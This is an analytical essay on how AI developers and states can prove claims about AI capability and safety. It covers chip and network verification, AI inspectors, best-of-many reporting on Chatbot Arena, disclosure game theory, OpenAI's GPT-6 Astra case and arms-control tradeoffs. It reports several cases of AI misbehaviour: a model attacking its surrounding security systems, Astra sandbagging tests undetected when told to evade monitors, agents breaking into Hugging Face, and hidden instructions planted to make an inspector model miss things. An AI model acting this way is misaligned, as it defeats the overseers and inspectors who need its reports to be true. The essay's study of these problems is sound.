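A rival state will want better evidence than company records, so most proposals for international verification concentrate on chips. Harack and colleagues judge that states could not verify rules on data-centre computing today, but could after about five years of serious effort. They assume difficult conditions throughout, for instance that states can train a large model across many small data centres. They expect verification of AI-enabled weapons to remain limited even after those five years.

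Harack and colleagues describe two technical routes. One uses confidential computing, a feature of some current chips that lets two parties run an agreed calculation on private data and see only the result. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative says this already works on a limited scale for less sensitive material. The other route adds equipment to the data centre's network to record hashes of everything that passes through. Harack and colleagues think developing this equipment might take only several months of focused work, but they leave open how much time and money it would take to install it widely. Both routes also need a neutral data centre that the parties build and guard together, and human inspectors to check the hardware. There are already millions of AI chips, far too many for people to inspect repeatedly, so the inspectors would check each site once and then return for repairs,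 challenges and random visits. AI labour does little to make those visits cheaper.

MIRI's proposal is a more detailed version of the network route. Devices on the cables record the traffic in and out of the AI servers and send the other side only hashes, while the owner keeps the original data. Later, the other side picks some hashes at random, and the owner has to feed the matching data into a sealed set of computers inside its own building. Those computers repeat the original calculation to check that the owner described it truthfully, and screen it for forbidden uses. Cankaya believes the records could identify every run of a model, along with the hardware and the time.

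Random checks reduce the number of records inspectors must examine. If one record in 10,000 is false, 30,000 random checks have a 95 percent chance of finding at least one false record. A cheat who must stay hidden has to escape every check. But Cankaya expects the system to screen millions of pieces of work a day even with sparse sampling, and to use AI inspectors to judge what the work was for. At that scale, the system would almost require cheap AI labour.

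The draft aims for a system that costs less than 10 percent of the price of the monitored hardware, ideally less than 1 percent, and can be installed in weeks or months. Nobody has built such a system, and Cankaya published the draft partly so that experts would point out its mistakes. Baker and colleagues are more cautious, and expect that cheaters could get around checks built into chips, or attached to them, until there is substantial progress in research and infrastructure.

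For a data centre with $10 billion of hardware, even 1 percent would come to $100 million, and at that price many developers would not find disclosure worthwhile. But most of that money goes on installing the system. After that, each proof costs little, so a developer that has the system can no longer give expense as its reason for staying silent.

### Why would both sides believe the inspector?

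Customers will suspect that an inspector chosen by the developer is lenient, and the developer will suspect that one chosen by a rival state is a spy. It also matters who built an AI inspector, because only a few companies make the most capable systems and the company under inspection may be one of them.

Rival states have had little luck with the obvious solution, a single machine that both sides trust. Cankaya recounts that nuclear arms control researchers spent three decades trying to build such electronics and failed with anything beyond extremely simple chips. In one experiment on ordinary chips, researchers hid a flaw so well that even an electron microscope would hardly have revealed it.

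MIRI's proposal avoids the problem by letting each side bring its own computers. Both sets run the same check on the same data, and nothing leaves the sealed environment unless their results match. The rival's computers therefore can't release a false accusation or a stolen secret on their own, and the owner's can't release a false pass. Both sides still have to inspect the cables and optical parts that control where the data goes, but these are simple enough to examine under a microscope.

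Either side can still block a result by making its computer disagree and calling the disagreement a fault, so silence again has a possible innocent explanation. If 1 percent of inspections fail for technical reasons, and outsiders cannot tell these from deliberate failures, the effect is the same as if each sender had a 99 percent chance of having evidence. In the simple model with free disclosure, every sender with a type below 0.09 would then claim a fault instead of disclosing. Cankaya suggests that the two sides agree on a maximum rate of faults, above which they start to suspect each other.

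Unlike human inspectors, AI inspectors can be copied, and a developer with a copy can practise in private until it finds a way to fool the inspector. The other side could keep the final version secret, but then the developer has less reason to trust it. Both sides could test the inspector on models whose faults they know, but this shows only that it catches the tricks the testers thought to include. MIRI's proposal partly addresses the problem by having the owner keep old records, so that the other side can examine them again with better software. Anyone who cheats would then have to fool future inspectors as well as current ones.

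### How long does a result last?

Developers now replace their leading models within months, so an upper limit on what a developer's AI can do goes out of date sooner than a lower limit. A developer that proved a score of 4 in March still has at least a 4 in September, since it can keep the model file, though the score may impress fewer people by then. A claim that the developer has at most a 4 can become false the day its next training run ends. Even for a model that never changes, that claim becomes less reliable as people find better ways of using it.

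Suppose a developer has a 10 percent chance each month of acquiring a model better than the one in its last upper-bound certificate. After six months, the certificate has a 47 percent chance of being wrong (1 − 0.9⁶). Monthly inspections would keep that chance at or below 10 percent. This is a strong argument for cheap AI labour, because a human team that takes three months per inspection cannot deliver a certificate less than three months old.

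Nuclear inspectors face a similar problem. Harack and colleagues mention "break out time", roughly how long a state would need to build a weapon, which helps determine how often inspectors have to visit. The equivalent for AI is the time a developer needs to go from what it has declared to something the audience fears. If further training could get it there in two weeks, monthly inspections would be too infrequent.

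Expiry also gives developers a new excuse. A developer can say that its certificate has lapsed and the next inspection is coming, and for a while this will be believable. The two sides can limit the excuse by agreeing on a timetable in advance. For example, they could require an inspection within two weeks of the end of every large training run.

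## What if developers choose which tests to run and report?

An AI inspector can confirm that a test result is genuine, but the result can still mislead people if the developer has many results and publishes only the favourable ones. This is called selective reporting. A developer can also avoid bad results by never running the tests that might produce them.

### The best of ten

Suppose a model's true score is 60, and each run of a test adds a normally distributed random error with a standard deviation of 5 points. The developer runs the test ten times and publishes the highest result, which is about 68 on average. Anyone who checks the record of that run will find nothing wrong with it.

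If buyers know there were ten runs, the developer gains nothing by hiding nine of them, because buyers will assume the missing results are bad. The ten results therefore unravel just as the five scores did.

If buyers don't know how many times a developer ran a test, a score of 68 could come from a strong model tested once or a weaker model tested ten times. A developer that reports no other results may have none, just as a sender that discloses nothing may have no evidence.

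Publishing only the best result does little harm if buyers know how many times each developer ran the test. If every developer ran it ten times and published the best score, buyers could subtract 8 and get a better estimate than a single run would give them, because the best of ten has a standard deviation of about 3 points, compared with 5 for a single run. The harm is greater when some developers run the test more times than others and buyers can't tell which ones. If buyers subtract 8 from every score, a developer that ran the test once looks 8 points worse than it is, so it has a reason to run the test ten times too.

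Cheap testing makes this problem worse, because developers can afford more runs.

| Runs behind the published score | Average overstatement, in points |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0 |
| 3 | 4.2 |
| 10 | 7.7 |
| 100 | 12.5 |
| 1,000 | 16.2 |

If AI labour made the test 100 times cheaper, a developer that used to pay for ten runs could pay for 1,000, and the overstatement would double.

### Twenty-seven versions of a model

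Something similar happened on Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard that scores models by visitors' votes. Visitors type a request, see answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) examined how developers used the site. Several of the researchers worked at Cohere, which had its own models on the leaderboard.

"The Leaderboard Illusion" used the unnamed models' answers about who had trained them to identify private testing on Chatbot Arena. It found that Meta tested 27 private versions in the run-up to the Llama 4 release, Google tested ten between January and March 2025, and academic labs tested none. A developer could see the scores of all its private versions and publish only the best.

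To estimate how much this raises a score, Singh and colleagues simulated versions whose scores averaged 1200. A developer that tested 20 versions and kept the best gained about 50 points. The researchers had first estimated a gain of about 100 points from only ten versions, and a summary box in the revised paper still gives that figure.

They also ran two live experiments. In the first, they submitted two identical copies of a Cohere model, which scored 1069 and 1052, with four other models ranked between them. The margins of error were around 20 points each, so chance alone would produce a gap like this. In the second, they submitted two different versions of a larger model, both of which had done well in Cohere's internal tests. These scored 1097 and 1059, with nine models in between. The margins of error still overlapped slightly, and one pair of versions can't show how large the gain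 usually is.

LMArena, the leaderboard's operator, replied in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*. Its main objection was that the simulated gain depends on how much the versions differ, and that the researchers had chosen that amount arbitrarily. *Feedback on Figure 7*, a technical note from LMArena, distinguishes between a version that scores highest because it was lucky with the voters and one that scores highest because it really is better. LMArena sees no problem with the second case, since a benchmark should help developers find their best model.

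The two sides give similar estimates of how much luck raises the best score among many versions. LMArena estimates about 11 points for 50 versions with 3,000 votes, and expects the gain to disappear as new votes come in. Singh and colleagues get 17.7 points for 50 identical copies, but they use an approximate formula that overestimates the gain, and the exact figure under the same assumptions is about 14. Most of the 50 points in their simulation therefore comes from real differences between versions.

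LMArena's defence works for a customer who will use the exact version that earned the score. It works less well for someone who takes the score as a sign of how good the developer's models are in general, because the winning version may be better only at pleasing Arena's voters. LMArena complained that Meta should have made clearer that it had customised its Llama 4 entry to appeal to human voters, in a statement quoted by the blogger Willison (2025). Singh and colleagues also found that training a model on Arena data more than doubled its win rate on a test with similar questions, from 23.5 to 49.9 percent, while its accuracy on a general knowledge exam hardly changed. LMArena objected that the first test uses an AI judge and no human votes. Even so, the experiment illustrates how a score can rise without much improvement elsewhere. Each private version also gives the developer more Arena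 data to train on.

LMArena also denied favouring large companies. It said that any developer could test private versions, and that it had published its policy in March 2024. Singh and colleagues suspected that only some developers knew they could.

The operator, now called Arena, has since changed some of its rules. It first promised to mark a score as provisional if a developer had tested more than ten versions in parallel. Arena's April policy, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026), marks the score of any anonymously tested model as preliminary until enough people have voted on it after release. A developer that wants a score just before release must also confirm in writing that the model is identical to the one it will release. But developers may still test several versions, see the results privately and withdraw any they don't like. The votes after release correct scores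 that were high by luck, but readers still cannot tell whether a score belongs to a developer's only version or to the best of 27.

### Choosing not to know

A developer that never runs a test has no result to hide. In the five-score example, suppose the developer learns its model's score only by running a test, and buyers pay 3 for an untested model.

If disclosure is voluntary, the developer can test in secret, prove a score of 4 or 5, and stay silent about anything lower. It then receives 3 if it scores 1, 2 or 3, and its actual score otherwise. This averages 3.6, which is 0.6 more than it would receive without testing, so testing is worthwhile if it costs less than 0.6. Once buyers realise this, they stop paying 3 for silence, and the scores unravel as before.

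Now suppose the law requires developers to publish every result they have. Buyers can then conclude that a silent developer has no results, because the law would have forced it to publish them. A developer that tests receives 3 on average, the same as one that doesn't, so nobody runs the test if it costs anything.

Matthews and Postlewaite (1985) found this effect in *Quality Testing and Disclosure* and called it paradoxical that a seller fails to test and disclose only if disclosure is mandatory. Mandatory disclosure here means that the seller must publish whatever it learns but does not have to test.

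Developers can test more than is good for society. The extra 0.6 a developer hopes to gain by testing in secret would come from buyers who overpay for bad models, so a developer might spend 0.5 on a test that benefits nobody else. Shavell (1994), in *Acquisition and Disclosure of Information Prior to Sale*, concluded that voluntary disclosure gives people too much incentive to gather information, and that sellers should have to disclose. He also distinguished mere foreknowledge from information that can raise the value of what is for sale. A developer that finds and fixes a fault can charge more for the improved model, so it may have a reason to test even when it must publish the result. Shavell found that buyers may need the freedom to keep silent, since a buyer who had to reveal that a plot of land contained oil would have little reason to look for it.

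With dangerous capabilities, too little testing is probably the bigger worry. Most of the people at risk are neither buyers nor sellers, so the price of the model won't reflect the harm to them. The developer can also gain much more from ignorance than in the five-score example. Suppose a regulator blocks any model it thinks is more than 30 percent likely to be able to help someone make a biological weapon, and it puts the chance at 20 percent for an untested model. The developer can then release the model without testing it. If it runs a reliable test and must publish the result, there is a 20 percent chance that the regulator will block the model, so the developer would rather not test, even if the test is free.

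### Does cheap evaluation remove the excuse?

Where a better reputation always brings a better price, very cheap evaluation should remove most of the excuse. Developers usually have some idea of how a model will do before they test it formally. One that expects a 4, perhaps because the model did well on smaller tests, gains 1 on average by running the full test, even if it has to publish the result. Silence then unravels from the most optimistic developers down, and if testing is free, only those with the worst expectations stay ignorant. (This kind of prior knowledge also complicates Shavell's case for mandatory disclosure. *Disclosure Rules in Contract Law* shows that a duty to disclose no longer produces the ideal outcome when owners already know more than buyers before they investigate.)

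In the regulator example, making the test free doesn't change the developer's choice, because an untested model already gets approval and a good result cannot improve on that. The choice would change if the regulator refused to approve untested models. Cheap evaluation makes such a rule easier to defend, since small developers could afford to comply.

Escudé gives a general condition that covers both cases. In his model, the sender starts with no more knowledge than the audience and can then secretly learn as much or as little as it likes for free. Suppose the sender could prove something that would leave it better off than the audience's initial belief does, even if the audience read the proof as sceptically as possible. Then the audience ends up knowing everything the sender has learned. This holds even when the evidence is only partially verifiable, which would typically stop unraveling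 if the sender had its information from the start. If the sender can't prove anything that good, as with the developer whose untested model gets approval, there is always an equilibrium in which it learns nothing and reports nothing, and no other equilibrium is better for it.

But even when the audience learns everything that the sender knows, the sender may have chosen to know very little. Suppose the regulator initially gives a model a 60 percent chance of being safe, and approves only models that it thinks are at least 90 percent likely to be safe. The developer can choose a test that every safe model passes, along with one in six dangerous ones. A model that passes is then safe with probability

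0.6 / (0.6 + 0.4 × 1/6) = 0.9,

so the regulator approves it. With this test the developer has a 67 percent chance of approval, compared with 60 percent if it used a perfect test. It has hidden nothing from the regulator, because it doesn't know whether its own model is one of the dangerous ones that pass.

A stricter standard leaves less room for this. If the regulator required 99 percent, the developer would need a test that only about one in 66 dangerous models could pass. *Test Design and Minimum Standards* (DeMarzo, Kremer and Skrzypacz, 2018) similarly finds that simple pass/fail tests are likely to dominate when sellers choose the test, and that a planner could make the market better informed by raising the standard. In Escudé's model, the audience does best if only conclusive good news is verifiable, because the sender then benefits only by learning the whole truth. This is hard to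 apply to AI safety, where evidence of an upper bound on what a model can do is rarely conclusive. If the regulator demands more certainty than any test can provide, the developer again has no reason to test.

### Which remedy closes which loophole?

Developers could register tests before running them, as medical researchers do with clinical trials. They would record the model version, the instructions, the number of attempts and the scoring rule, and a public register would later show whether they had reported the result. This would prevent them from quietly dropping a bad result or switching to a more flattering measure afterwards. But they could still run the test privately first and register it only once they knew the model would pass.

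With a fixed battery, every developer runs the same tests and publishes every score, so no developer can pick the tests that suit its model, and a missing score is easy to notice. A developer can still try ten versions of the model and submit the best, or train the model for those tests. Dangers outside the battery also go unmeasured.

Counting every run deals with the best-of-ten problem, since buyers who know the number of runs can correct for it. Singh and colleagues wanted Arena to go further by permanently publishing every score, including those of private versions, and limiting private testing to, for example, three versions at a time. On its own, a limit of three runs would only reduce the overstatement in the noisy test example from 7.7 points to 4.2. The count also has to be complete, so the inspector should keep the tasks on its own system and log each run. Otherwise, the developer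 could practise on them elsewhere.

An inspector that chooses the tests and keeps them secret until the day of the inspection prevents developers from picking lenient tests and rehearsing. But secrecy may have drawbacks. Dave, Truong and colleagues (2026) simulated a market with six AI developers and 51 groups of customers in *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem*. When the simulated evaluator kept its test questions and their weights private, scores matched customer satisfaction more closely on most benchmarks, but less closely on a few. Dave and colleagues present this as a hypothesis to investigate, because they chose many features of the simulated market by hand.

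None of these measures forces a developer to test. To do that, a regulator would need to require testing on a fixed timetable, or treat an untested model as if it had failed.

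## What if high capability is good news to some and bad news to others?

A developer's announcement usually reaches several audiences at once. A high score may attract customers and investors but alarm regulators, and it may either deter a rival state or provoke it into a race. Safety claims can also divide audiences. Proof that a model can't find unknown software flaws would please a regulator, but a security firm would conclude that the model is too weak to buy.

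Unraveling normally relies on every sender wanting to be thought a higher type, but mixed reactions alone don't have to stop it. Suppose each developer receives the net value of whatever score outsiders think its model has:

| Score | Customers pay | Regulation costs | Net value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| 2 | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| 3 | 6 | 1 | 5 |
| 4 | 8 | 5 | 3 |
| 5 | 10 | 9 | 1 |

The net values run from 1 to 5, as in the original five-score example, only in a different order. If everyone is silent, each developer gets the average of 3, so developers with a score of 2 or 3 disclose. The average for the rest falls to 2, which makes a developer with a 4 disclose, and then to 1.5, which makes a developer with a 1 disclose. Only a developer with a 5 stays silent, and outsiders take silence to mean that a model is strong enough to attract heavy regulation. (This takes upper-bound evidence,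 or a developer with a 5 could pass for one with a 3.)

### Arrows between types

Unraveling is more likely to fail when a developer's own type affects which type it would like to pass for. *Certifiable Pre-Play Communication* (Hagenbach, Koessler and Perez-Richet, 2014) offers a way to check whether full disclosure is still possible. It uses a diagram with a dot for each type and an arrow from one dot to another if a sender of the first type would rather pass for the second than have the audience know the truth. If each type can prove exactly what it is and the arrows form no loops, full disclosure is a possible equilibrium.

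To see why, take any group of types that could have sent the same vague message, or stayed silent. Start at any dot in the group. If an arrow from another dot in the group points to it, move to that other dot, and repeat. Without a cycle you can never revisit a dot, so you must eventually reach one that no arrow from within the group points to. Hagenbach and colleagues call this a worst-case type. If the audience attributes the vague message to that type, no sender in the group gains by being vague.

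In the table above, every arrow points from a lower net value to a higher one, so the arrows can't form a cycle. Hagenbach and colleagues also show that cycles are impossible if, whenever one type of sender gains by looking stronger, every higher type gains by it too.

The condition guarantees that full disclosure is an equilibrium, but there may be others. Shishkin, Titova and Zhang (2026) show in *Withholding Verifiable Information* how this happens when the audience has only a few possible responses. In a simplified version of their example, quality is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, and a buyer buys only if it expects quality of at least 0.75. If every seller above 0.5 proves only that its quality is above 0.5, the buyer expects an average quality of 0.75 and buys. Sellers between 0.5 and 0.75 would lose the sale if they proved their exact quality, and sellers above 0.75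 have no reason to prove more because they already make the sale.

### A leader and a laggard

Suppose that a developer either leads the field or lags behind, and only the developer knows which. A lagging developer gets 0 if outsiders know that it lags and 2 if they think it leads, perhaps because it needs investors. A leading developer gets 1 if outsiders know that it leads, because it can still use its best model for its own research, and 3 if they think it lags, because it would like regulators and rivals to leave it alone. Each type would rather pass for the other, so the arrows form a cycle.

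Suppose payoffs vary in proportion to the audience's belief, and let q be the probability that outsiders give to a silent developer being the leader. The payoffs from silence are:

lagging developer: 2q

leading developer: q + 3(1 − q) = 3 − 2q

A lagging developer gets 0 by disclosing and 2q by staying silent, so it will disclose only if q = 0. A leading developer gets 1 by disclosing and 3 − 2q by staying silent, so it will disclose only if q = 1. No belief satisfies both conditions, so full disclosure fails even though proof is free. At q = 0.5, for example, the lagging developer gets 1 by staying silent instead of 0, and the leading developer gets 2 instead of 1.

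The only equilibrium is for both leading and lagging developers to stay silent. If outsiders are at all unsure whether a silent developer leads or lags, both types strictly prefer silence. If outsiders are certain that every silent developer is of one type, a developer of the other type will stay silent to exploit their mistake.

States can have similar incentives. A weak state may want to exaggerate its AI to deter an attack, while a strong one may want to play its AI down so that rivals don't rush to catch up. (Iraq under Saddam Hussein had to satisfy UN inspectors without looking weak to Iran.)

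The cycle breaks if either type stops wanting to pass for the other. For example, if government contracts raised a known leader's payoff from 1 to 4, the leading developer would no longer want to pass for a laggard. Outsiders could then treat silence as a sign of lagging, and neither type would gain by staying silent.

Full disclosure is sometimes possible even when there is a cycle, because the no-cycle condition is sufficient but not necessary. In an example from Hagenbach and colleagues, a decision-maker chooses between two policies or keeps the status quo. An expert knows which policy is better but may secretly favour the other one. Experts who favour the worse policy want to pass for one another, which creates a cycle. But if the decision-maker keeps the status quo whenever an expert is vague, and every expert dislikes the status quo even more than the policy they oppose, all the experts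 tell the truth.

The same could happen with the two developers. If customers and regulators refused to deal with any developer whose position they were unsure of, and a silent developer's payoff fell to −1 as a result, both types would disclose. Payoffs would then no longer vary in proportion to belief, because a developer would do worse when others were unsure of its type than when they were certain of it, whichever type it was.

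Some experimental evidence suggests that cycles matter. Hagenbach and Perez (2018), in *Communication with evidence in the lab*, had people play disclosure games with different patterns of arrows. Senders disclosed fully if their interests matched the audience's, while others sent vague messages. Audiences did worse and senders did better in games with a cycle.

### Could a developer tell only its customers?

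A leading developer might escape the conflict by proving its lead to customers in private. Suppose its payoff is 3 if nobody thinks it leads, rises by 2 if customers think it does, and falls by 4 if regulators and rivals think so. If everyone knows, its payoff is 3 + 2 − 4 = 1, as before. A lagging developer also gains 2 if customers think it leads, but loses nothing to regulators, because rules for leading models don't affect it.

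If the leading developer can show its proof to customers privately, it gains the 2 from them without alarming anyone else. Customers would suspect that any developer offering no proof had less capable AI, so silence towards them would unravel in the usual way.

Leaks could undo this. If regulators and rivals would otherwise assume the leading developer is behind, a leak lowers its payoff by 4, so private proof is worthwhile only if the chance of a leak is below one half. With 14 customers, each with an independent 5 percent chance of leaking, the chance of at least one leak is 51 percent. An AI inspector that gave customers only a yes or no would protect the technical details, but a leaked "yes" would be enough to alarm a regulator.

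Regulators and rivals may find out without a leak. If several security firms suddenly sign expensive contracts with one developer, outsiders can guess what those firms saw. A regulator could also ask for the same demonstration, and the developer could hardly claim to have no evidence. A leading developer that expects this effectively has to choose between disclosing to everyone and disclosing to no one.

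Private disclosure to a regulator has a similar weakness, since any new restrictions would suggest to everyone else what the regulator had learned.

### GPT-6 Astra and the Critical level

OpenAI's statements about its model GPT-6 Astra are a useful test because they were good news for some audiences and bad news for others. OpenAI's policy on severe risks, the *Preparedness Framework* (2025), defines a "Critical" level of cyber capability. A model reaches this level if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such systems given only a general goal. Companies that defend networks might pay a lot for such a model, while a regulator would worry about who else could use it.

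On 7 August 2026, before releasing Astra, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it "cannot rule out" that Astra had reached this level. It had come to this conclusion only the night before. The post gave no test scores, and SiliconANGLE noted that OpenAI did not specify which of the two criteria Astra had met. Outsiders therefore had little evidence beyond OpenAI's own statement.

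The evidence came on 1 September, when OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reported that Astra had reached the Critical level and scored 100 percent on ExploitBench, a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks. OpenAI worried that Astra might have seen some of those flaws in training, so it built a second test from 20 recently disclosed ones. During that test, Astra found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. OpenAI said it was disclosing them to the software's maintainers, who could check that the flaws were real. This is fairly strong evidence of a lower bound on Astra's capability.

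The same page also included safety results, which matter to regulators. When testers tried to get around the models' refusals, Astra refused 91.5 percent of forbidden cyber requests, compared with 59 percent for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. In another test, Sol tried to attack the surrounding security systems instead of doing its assigned task 56 percent of the time, while Astra never did. A developer that can prove both capability and safety has less to fear from a mixed audience. But some customers will see a drawback, because OpenAI warned that its safeguards could slow or stop legitimate work, including defensive security work.

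### Why did OpenAI announce it?

In the two-type example, a leading developer stays silent. But OpenAI spoke up weeks before release, when it was still unsure of the result. It may have expected to gain more from customers and investors than it would lose elsewhere, in which case there was no cycle. Or it may have thought that silence would not last, or that it was obliged to speak.

OpenAI's explanation is that transparency with the public and with safety and security experts is important. Its framework supports this only partly, because it commits OpenAI to publishing test results for "major deployments". That covers the September statements better than the August one, since Astra was still in development in August. But the framework also lets employees ask for a summary of test results, subject to limits on sensitive information, so the finding might have been hard to keep secret. OpenAI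 had also described the precautions it was taking in June 2025, when its models were approaching the "High" level in biology, and people who remembered that might have found silence about Astra suspicious.

OpenAI may also have made the finding public for commercial advantage, since "Critical" is an impressive label for a product that is about to go on sale. The delay and extra computing that OpenAI reported are only weak evidence against this explanation. According to its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, the company had paused some training for two weeks, and monitoring was adding roughly 20 percent to the computing needed for the work it covered. But some of these burdens followed from a separate security breach, and the framework requires safeguards for a Critical model during development whether or not the public knows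 about it.

A less flattering disclosure is harder to explain as advertising. On release day, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reported that Astra's written reasoning was harder to monitor than Sol's. When testers instructed Astra to evade the monitors, it could deliberately underperform on tests without being caught. But this was one clearly unfavourable finding among seven points, which were mostly improvements, and admitting a fault can make the other claims more believable.

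OpenAI was also under outside pressure. In July, during a cyber evaluation, its AI agents had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that OpenAI and other leading developers faced increased scrutiny after such incidents. If Astra had later caused harm and OpenAI was found to have known about its abilities, the penalty for concealing them could have been severe. New laws may also have mattered. In May, OpenAI (2026) had published a document explaining how its practices fit California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI.

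One case isn't enough to tell these explanations apart, because the framework, the coming product launch and the outside pressure all gave OpenAI a reason to disclose in the same few weeks. Outsiders also don't know how many other developers had a similar result and said nothing. A better test would be a dangerous finding about a model that the developer never intends to sell. If commercial advantage is the main motive, we would expect the developer to keep quiet, unless it hopes to impress investors. If the main motive is a promise to publish, disclosure depends on whether the promise covers models that stay inside the company, and OpenAI's promise about major deployments might not.

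## What if proving one thing reveals another?

A developer or state may be willing to show a rival how strong it is, but not how it became strong or where it is vulnerable. If one inspection reveals all of this together, proving its strength also harms it. Cheaper checking does not remove this harm, because even a free inspection could give away a developer's training method.

In the simple model of costly proof, the disclosure threshold was twice the cost. If checking costs 0.05 and exposure costs another 0.2, the bottom half of senders stay silent. Even if checking is free, the bottom 40 percent still stay silent.

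A fee may be the same for everyone, but the strongest developers often have the most valuable secrets to lose. In the five-score example, suppose that proving a score of 5 would show rivals how the developer trained its model, a loss of 4.5, and that the other developers have no such secrets. Disclosing would leave that developer with only 0.5, so it stays silent. Developers with a 4 and then a 3 disclose as before. Because the developer with a 5 is still in the silent group with those scoring 1 and 2, the buyer pays 2.67 for silence, and the developer with a 2 has no reason to disclose.

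### A strong army with a weak point

The earlier example of two countries on the verge of war shows how exposure can prevent a deal that both would prefer. War costs each country 0.1, and country B expects 0.6 from fighting if it is strong and 0.2 if it is weak. Country A made the low offer when it thought both equally likely. More generally, if q is the chance that B is strong, A expects:

low offer of 0.2: 0.8(1 − q) + 0.2q = 0.8 − 0.6q

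high offer of 0.6: 0.4

A does better with the low offer whenever q is below two thirds, and a strong B then fights.

A would offer B exactly 0.6 if B were proven strong, so B has no reason to refuse or invite an inspection.

DiGiovanni and Clifton adapted the example from a model by Branislav Slantchev and Ahmer Tarar. In the 2022 version of their paper, they wrote that a strong country with no other secret "prefers" to prove its strength, but their formulas give it the same payoff with or without proof. The published version, *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* (2023), leaves this claim out of its main text. Full disclosure is still a possible equilibrium, because a country that doesn't care either way might disclose, and A could then treat silence as weakness. But the country would strictly prefer to disclose only if A offered more than 0.6.

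B might also have a weak point, such as a command bunker under one of two hills. In this illustration, A gains 0.05 and B loses 0.15 if A attacks the right hill, and A loses 0.15 if it attacks the wrong one. As long as A thinks the bunker is equally likely to be under either hill, it expects to lose 0.05 by attacking, so it leaves both alone. But inspectors who come to assess B's army will also see the bunker. A then offers 0.6 and attacks the bunker anyway, which leaves B with 0.45, so a strong B would rather keep the inspectors out and fight.

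Any loss from exposure would have stopped B from offering proof, because B gained nothing from proof. If B could count on half of the 0.2 that peace saves, it would accept a loss from exposure of up to 0.1.

A can't treat B's refusal as a sign of weakness, since both a strong B and a weak B would refuse. (A strong country may also want to look weak in case war does come, because an enemy that underestimates it is easier to surprise.)

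Small leaks that are harmless on their own can do damage in combination. With these numbers, A attacks only if it is more than 75 percent sure of the location. One clue that makes A 70 percent sure does B no harm. A second, independent clue of the same quality makes A 84 percent sure, so A attacks.

### How much should an inspector see?

The political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argued in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020) that this problem, which they call the transparency-security tradeoff, is the main obstacle to arms control. An inspection has to be intrusive enough to catch cheating, but that may also expose military secrets. For example, inspectors who check that an army isn't using a banned weapon may learn which weapons it does use. If every inspection is either too weak to reassure the other side or too revealing to accept, the states may prefer an arms race.

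Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, apply the idea to a treaty against building superintelligent AI. They draw on work by Vaynman and Tristan Volpe on how easily inspectors can tell a technology's military uses from its civilian ones, and how widely a state uses it. Inspectors have to look more closely when the uses are hard to tell apart, and a close look reveals more when the technology is widely used.

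General-purpose AI does badly on both counts, so Katzke and Futerman think arms control for AI as a whole is unlikely to succeed. They are more hopeful about a treaty limited to superintelligence. Building superintelligence would need enormous data centres, which satellites can already detect, and neither the economy nor the army would depend on a system that doesn't yet exist. States could also keep these data centres separate from the ones that run military AI, so that inspectors would learn less about the military systems.

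Katzke and Futerman also argue that inspections don't have to be very thorough, because both sides would lose so much in a race. Suppose mutual restraint is worth 10 to each state and a race is worth 1. A state that holds back alone gets 0, and one that races alone gets 2. Each state then does best to hold back if it thinks the other is more than 11 percent likely to do the same. A fairly superficial inspection could provide that much confidence.

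This depends heavily on how tempting it is to race alone. If racing alone were worth 9 instead of 2, each state would need to be more than 50 percent confident. The projects may also be hard to keep separate, since a state could use the same chips to train a leading model and to run ordinary AI services. Katzke and Futerman note that control would become harder if developers could spread training across many sites or needed far fewer chips.

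An inspection could expose several kinds of AI secrets. A model's weights, the numbers that training produces, are probably the most valuable, because anyone who copies them has the model. Training methods can leak through code, logs or internal messages. An inspector that tests a developer's safeguards ends up with a list of ways around them. States may worry more about the locations of smaller data centres. Katzke and Futerman warn that a rival might attack data centres and chip factories to stop a superintelligence project.

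How much an inspection exposes depends on the claim being checked. A developer can demonstrate what a model can do without showing anyone its weights or code. But to prove that it has no better model, the developer may have to open its records, chips and staff to inspectors. Proof of this upper limit, which would reassure a regulator or a rival, therefore tends to expose the most.

### An inspector that reports one fact

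Partial disclosure is one way to avoid exposure. If B could prove its strength without revealing the bunker, nobody could exploit the inspection. DiGiovanni and Clifton show that unraveling can then lead B to disclose its strength while keeping the bunker's location secret. A can make a peaceful offer without knowing the location.

Human inspectors can't forget what they have seen, but *Conditional Recall* (2025) explores what would happen if they could. In one example, each country sends a general to examine the other's weapons, and the generals then negotiate. The generals remember what they saw only under certain conditions, so a country can reveal a secret weapon without the other side walking away from the talks and using what it learned.

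An AI inspector could do something similar. The two sides agree on a model and a question, and the sender loads its confidential material into a sealed computer. The model reads all of it and releases only its answer to that question. The computer then erases the material and the model's record of it. One name for this set-up is a trusted model environment. An NDAI agreement, named after the non-disclosure agreement (NDA), applies the same idea to business. An inventor's AI agent can show an idea to an investor's agent inside secure hardware, and if they don't agree on a price, the investor never learns the idea.

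All of this depends on the computer staying sealed. A chip that costs $10 million to break into may protect an invention worth $1 million, but it won't stop a state from stealing weights worth $1 billion. The sender must also be sure that nobody copied the computer's contents before it erased them.

The two sides also have to trust the model. The sender chooses what the model reads, so it could hide instructions in its documents that make the model overlook something. The other side could have trained the model to leak secrets. Limiting the model's output to yes or no helps, but in the war example a single yes or no can reveal which hill hides the bunker. A rigged model might also reveal this by finishing at an even or an odd second. Repeated questions are risky even if the model isn't rigged, because the answers to 20 yes-or-no questions can single out one possibility among a million.

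The sender doesn't need perfect security if disclosure brings it some benefit. Suppose A promises B 0.65 instead of 0.6 if B proves it is strong. B would then accept an inspector with up to a one in three chance of revealing the bunker, because the gain of 0.05 offsets an expected loss of a third of 0.15. A would keep 0.35, which is still more than the 0.2 it expects from war.

For more valuable secrets, even a small chance of a leak is expensive. A 1 percent chance of losing weights worth $1 billion costs a developer $10 million on average. Frequent inspections keep upper-bound evidence up to date, but each one adds to the risk. If every monthly inspection has a 1 percent chance of causing a leak, the chance of at least one leak in a year is 11 percent.

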